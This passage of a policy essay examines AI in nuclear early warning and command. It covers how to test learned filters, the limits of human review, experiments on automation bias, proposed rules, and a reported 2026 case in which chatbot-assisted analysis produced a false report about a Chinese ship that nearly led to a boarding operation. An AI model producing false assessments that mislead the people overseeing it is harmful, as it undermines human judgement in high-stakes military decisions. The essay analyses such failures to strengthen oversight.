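A good average result is weak evidence that a model works in rare conditions. If strong reflections make up 0.1% of the recordings, a model that misclassifies all of them can still classify 99.9% of the recordings correctly. Developers would need to report results separately for each condition that has caused or might cause trouble.

The most direct test is to leave a condition out of the training data. Engineers could train a model without any recordings from around the equinoxes, then test it on those recordings. They could do the same with one satellite, one region or one type of missile at a time. Passing would show that the model can handle at least some conditions absent from its training data.

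Engineers can always make a learned filter reject more reflections by letting it miss more missiles. For a fair comparison, they should therefore test the fixed rules and the learned model on the same recordings, with simulated missiles added, and set both to miss the same share of those missiles. If the rules then let through 100 of 1,000 reflections and the model lets through 20, the model is better at rejecting known reflections.

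Even that result would be weaker than it looks if all 1,000 reflections came from five evenings, because images taken minutes apart show much the same clouds and so are not independent tests. Developers should report how many separate days, seasons and satellites their data cover.

They should also show how the model handles the signals that troubled people most. The Space Force presumably has records of the detections that led to conference calls. If a model rejected many of those while keeping the real launches, that would be much better evidence than a large cut in tracks that operators already dismiss easily. Outside researchers cannot run this test on secret recordings, but the Space Force could have a separate office run it on data the developers have never seen.

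## Human judgement and rules for AI in nuclear command

Because learned models can fail under unfamiliar conditions, governments and many experts want a person to review the models' output and make any decision about nuclear weapons, which they usually call keeping a "human in the loop". How much safety the reviewer adds depends on whether they can check the output against other information. Officers usually could in the past alarms, but reviewers might find it harder with an AI system that has already merged the sensor data into a single assessment.

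### Human review in June 1980

In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig uses these alarms, caused by a failed chip, to argue that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. Officers had direct sensor data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a display of random numbers. Podvig sees no good reason to have called even the lowest-level conference on either day, let alone to have let the 3 June alarm run for 33 minutes.

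Podvig mainly blames the procedures. Officers worked through checklists written by people who assumed that the Soviet Union could attack at any minute, and the checklists had no option such as "I don't trust this thing". Hart and Goldwater had asked whether a checklist could cover every situation or whether officers should weigh it against their own judgement, but they left the question open. Podvig thinks the June alarms show how easily officers can follow the checklist over their own judgement.

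He then asks readers to imagine that the false display had been an assessment by a sophisticated AI program. An officer who doubted it could still call NORAD, but the call might not resolve the doubt if NORAD did not know how the program had reached its conclusion. In 1980 the call helped because NORAD's own display received its data by another route.

Podvig's argument applies beyond AI. He concludes that the design of the command network and the assumptions behind its procedures matter more than whether the technology is old or new. He considers people in the loop vital but warns against overestimating them.

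The same history can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that people stopped every alarm. In June 1980 they suspected an error within minutes and took only reversible steps. Podvig mostly criticizes them for taking too long, which is a serious fault when warning times are short but a different one from believing the alarm.

The record is too short to prove much by itself. If the eight alarms from 1960 to 1995 count as equal tests, the calculation used earlier for quiet periods gives an upper limit of 31% on the chance that officers would fail to stop the next one. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 possible threats to North America that officers evaluated over 18 months without mistaking any for a real attack, which lowers the limit to about 2%. But most of those were probably easy cases, and all came in peacetime.

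The officers who stopped these alarms also had information besides the alarm itself. Their success is good evidence that reviewers can catch false alarms when they have other information to check, but little evidence that they can do so when they see only an AI program's conclusion.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output over other evidence. The opposite error, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to military accidents. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems misidentified aircraft and three people died, partly because crews relied on automated settings by default. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting correct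 information from the ship's own combat system, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

Kahn and colleagues provide some of the most direct experimental evidence on future officers. In May 2025 they tested how well 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, could tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an AI program or a human analyst then offered advice, which could be wrong, and the cadet could change the answer.

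The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and done the same task in an earlier survey in nine countries. The table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which the picture contained enough information to find the right answer.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
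| Followed wrong advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The study's headline figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate the problem because the advice was correct in about half of the rounds. When the advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about one time in twelve and civilians nearly one time in five.

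The figures of about 45% for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But their totals of 516 and 1,592 rounds are almost exactly the numbers expected for all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 45% therefore probably includes many people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the study does not show that people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

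The difference between cadets and civilians is more convincing, though training may not be the cause. The civilians' practice score of 52% was hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. But the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots became widely used, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

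The experiment also tested only how people respond to wrong advice, not whether they miss something when a machine raises no alarm. Such misses matter most with software that hides rejected missile tracks from operators.

Knowing a little about AI may make people more willing to defer to it. In the full survey of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least AI background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. The advice was often right, so some of these changes were improvements, and the figures measure deference more than error. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make some officers too trusting of it.

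A more accurate machine may also make its reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical case, a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and its reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so an error gets through once in 10,000 cases. If engineers halve the program's error rate but the reviewer comes to trust it and catches only half of the errors, an error gets through more often, once in 4,000 cases.

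One possible remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this with 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university. Some recorded their own answer to a classroom problem before seeing an AI recommendation, and others saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was misleading, those who answered first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. If 50% of the others were right, about 66% of those who answered first would be. When the recommendation was good, the order made no statistically significant difference.

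Trainee teachers are very different from missile warning officers, but the procedure would be easy to try in an exercise, with officers recording what the satellites and radars show before they see an AI assessment. This would add perhaps half a minute, which is acceptable for a land-based missile but less so for one fired from a submarine near the coast. The West Point cadets also answered before they received advice, so their error rates might have been higher if they had seen the AI's answer first.

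### The Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of AI. CNN revealed the case on 18 September (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

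This case shows how people can handle a false AI assessment during a war, which experiments with students cannot show. No satellite or radar reported an attack, and the published accounts do not mention nuclear forces.

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific and had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). CNN, citing four anonymous sources, reported that US forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials found the error shortly before the planned operation, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

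Brittiney V (2026) writes in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification*, a newsletter's retelling of the CNN report, that the analyst used AI a second time, to put the conclusion into the format of a standard intelligence report. If this is correct, the format may have hidden how weak the evidence was, because officers are used to treating such reports as checked. The test data of November 1979 were convincing for a similar reason.

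Passing such a report to more people adds little protection if they all rely on the same document. Suppose two reviewers each accept a wrong assessment 8% of the time, roughly the cadets' rate. If their errors are independent, both will accept it about 0.6% of the time. But if the second reviewer reads only what the first approved, the figure may stay close to 8%. In the ship case, someone eventually investigated the report itself, according to Brittiney V.

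The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* repeats a claim that the mistake "almost started a war". That is hard to judge, because boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been a grave step, but China could have responded in many ways short of war. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, writes that the incident could have led to human extinction, which the reported facts do not come close to establishing. They better support his point that the model misled people who were directly supervising it.

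*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) contrasts the case with Petrov's. Petrov distrusted his computer, while the people who first handled the report on the ship seem to have trusted theirs. But Petrov also had satellite images to check. It is not publicly known what the officers who received the ship report could check, or whether they knew AI had helped write it.

### Proposals for AI in nuclear command

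Supporters of AI in nuclear command mostly want it to assist human decisions rather than replace them. Agahi argues that in a crisis analysts may be unable to process all the data from satellites, radars and intelligence quickly enough, and that AI could give them a clearer picture. But she distinguishes detecting a launch from judging whether it is a threat, which requires an understanding of the political and military situation that AI may lack. The Soviet launches of March 1980, for example, were real but were for training.

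In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues looked for security benefits as well as risks. They thought the United States, Russia and China would probably all explore nuclear uses of AI. The AI Frontiers essay *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war anytime soon.

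Slovic and Lin (2026) hold a view close to that essay's title, but they are much more worried. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October, they argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war while people remain nominally in charge. AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than leaders can absorb them, and even accurate information can lead to bad decisions.

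In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults considered a scenario in which the US could win a ground war with Iran, but a nuclear strike would end it sooner without further US military deaths. Support for the strike was 31.6% when it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% when it would kill two million. When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%.

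The participants had accurate casualty estimates, so better information would not have solved the problem. The experiment did not involve AI, a false alarm or anyone with authority over nuclear weapons. It supports the claims that people judge nuclear options badly and that it matters which options appear on the screen, but it does not show that AI makes this worse.

A hypothetical case in the same article is closer to early warning. AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. A better sensor or classifier would not prevent this mistake.

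The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, proposes that all nuclear-armed states carry out fail-safe reviews, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of how to prevent the accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The organisation wants these reviews to include AI even where it is used outside the command system, as in intelligence analysis. It argues that human control means little if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they cannot keep up without it.

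It also argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. The alarms of 1960 and 1980 suggest that these assumptions were already doubtful. A review could still do a lot of good, especially if reviewers trace each AI output to the people who use it and ask what else those people can see. A general assurance that someone is in the loop would be of little use. The reviewers would need access to secret systems and enough independence to publish at least their main criticisms, because otherwise the officials responsible for a weakness could ignore it.

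A few people want more automation in nuclear command. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own version of the Soviet Perimeter system to guarantee retaliation if an attack kills its leaders (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*).

Schwartz and Horowitz worry that states could use automation to coerce others. In a survey experiment, they presented British members of parliament and the public with a hypothetical crisis in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. Schwartz and Horowitz consider such a system incredibly dangerous but fear that a state might find it tempting.

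An automated threat is more credible because the leader cannot easily back out of it. For the same reason, nobody may be able to stop the system after a false alarm. The system would also have to detect a NATO intervention, which is much harder to identify than a nuclear explosion. It might mistake a border patrol, an exercise or a stray aircraft for an intervention, with no officer like Petrov to question the alarm.

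### What the rules cover

Existing rules deal mainly with the final decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control that decision. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, and suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states or, failing that, having leaders make separate declarations. But the two presidents promised less than this description implies, because a president who ordered a launch based on a false AI assessment would still have made the decision personally.

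US law has a similar gap. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision does not mention warning data. The Biden administration had gone further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to "informing" the president's decisions as well as executing them. That wording plausibly covers warning, but a later administration can change the policy.

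In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. About 115 states voted for it and more than 40 abstained. Fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia, which have by far the largest arsenals. The resolution covers the whole command system, so it arguably extends to warning, but it does not bind any state.

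Only one of these commitments, a 2023 political declaration on military AI, deals directly with automation bias. It calls on states to train users of military AI to understand the systems' limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

| Rule | Launch decision | Warning data | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
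| US-China statement, 2024 | Covered | Not covered | None |
| US defence act for 2025 | Covered | Not mentioned | Statement of policy in law |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Covered | Covered by "informing" | None |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Covered | Arguably covered | None |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Not specifically | Covered through training for military AI | None |

The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* welcomes the consensus on human control but warns that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in the information they receive. It calls on leaders to order a thorough examination of every part of the decision process, including conventional sensors and intelligence.

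A rule for warning data would have to be more specific than a promise of human control. It could require that officers always see the satellite and radar results separately, and that an AI assessment never count as a second source if it uses the same data as the first. Both requirements would address Richter and Tom's concern about merged assessments.

States could adopt such rules without waiting for an agreement, because each has its own reasons to avoid acting on a false alarm. Checking that a rival had adopted them would be much harder. An inspector would need to see the warning software and the officers' displays, and few governments would allow that, because the same information could help an attacker deceive the system.
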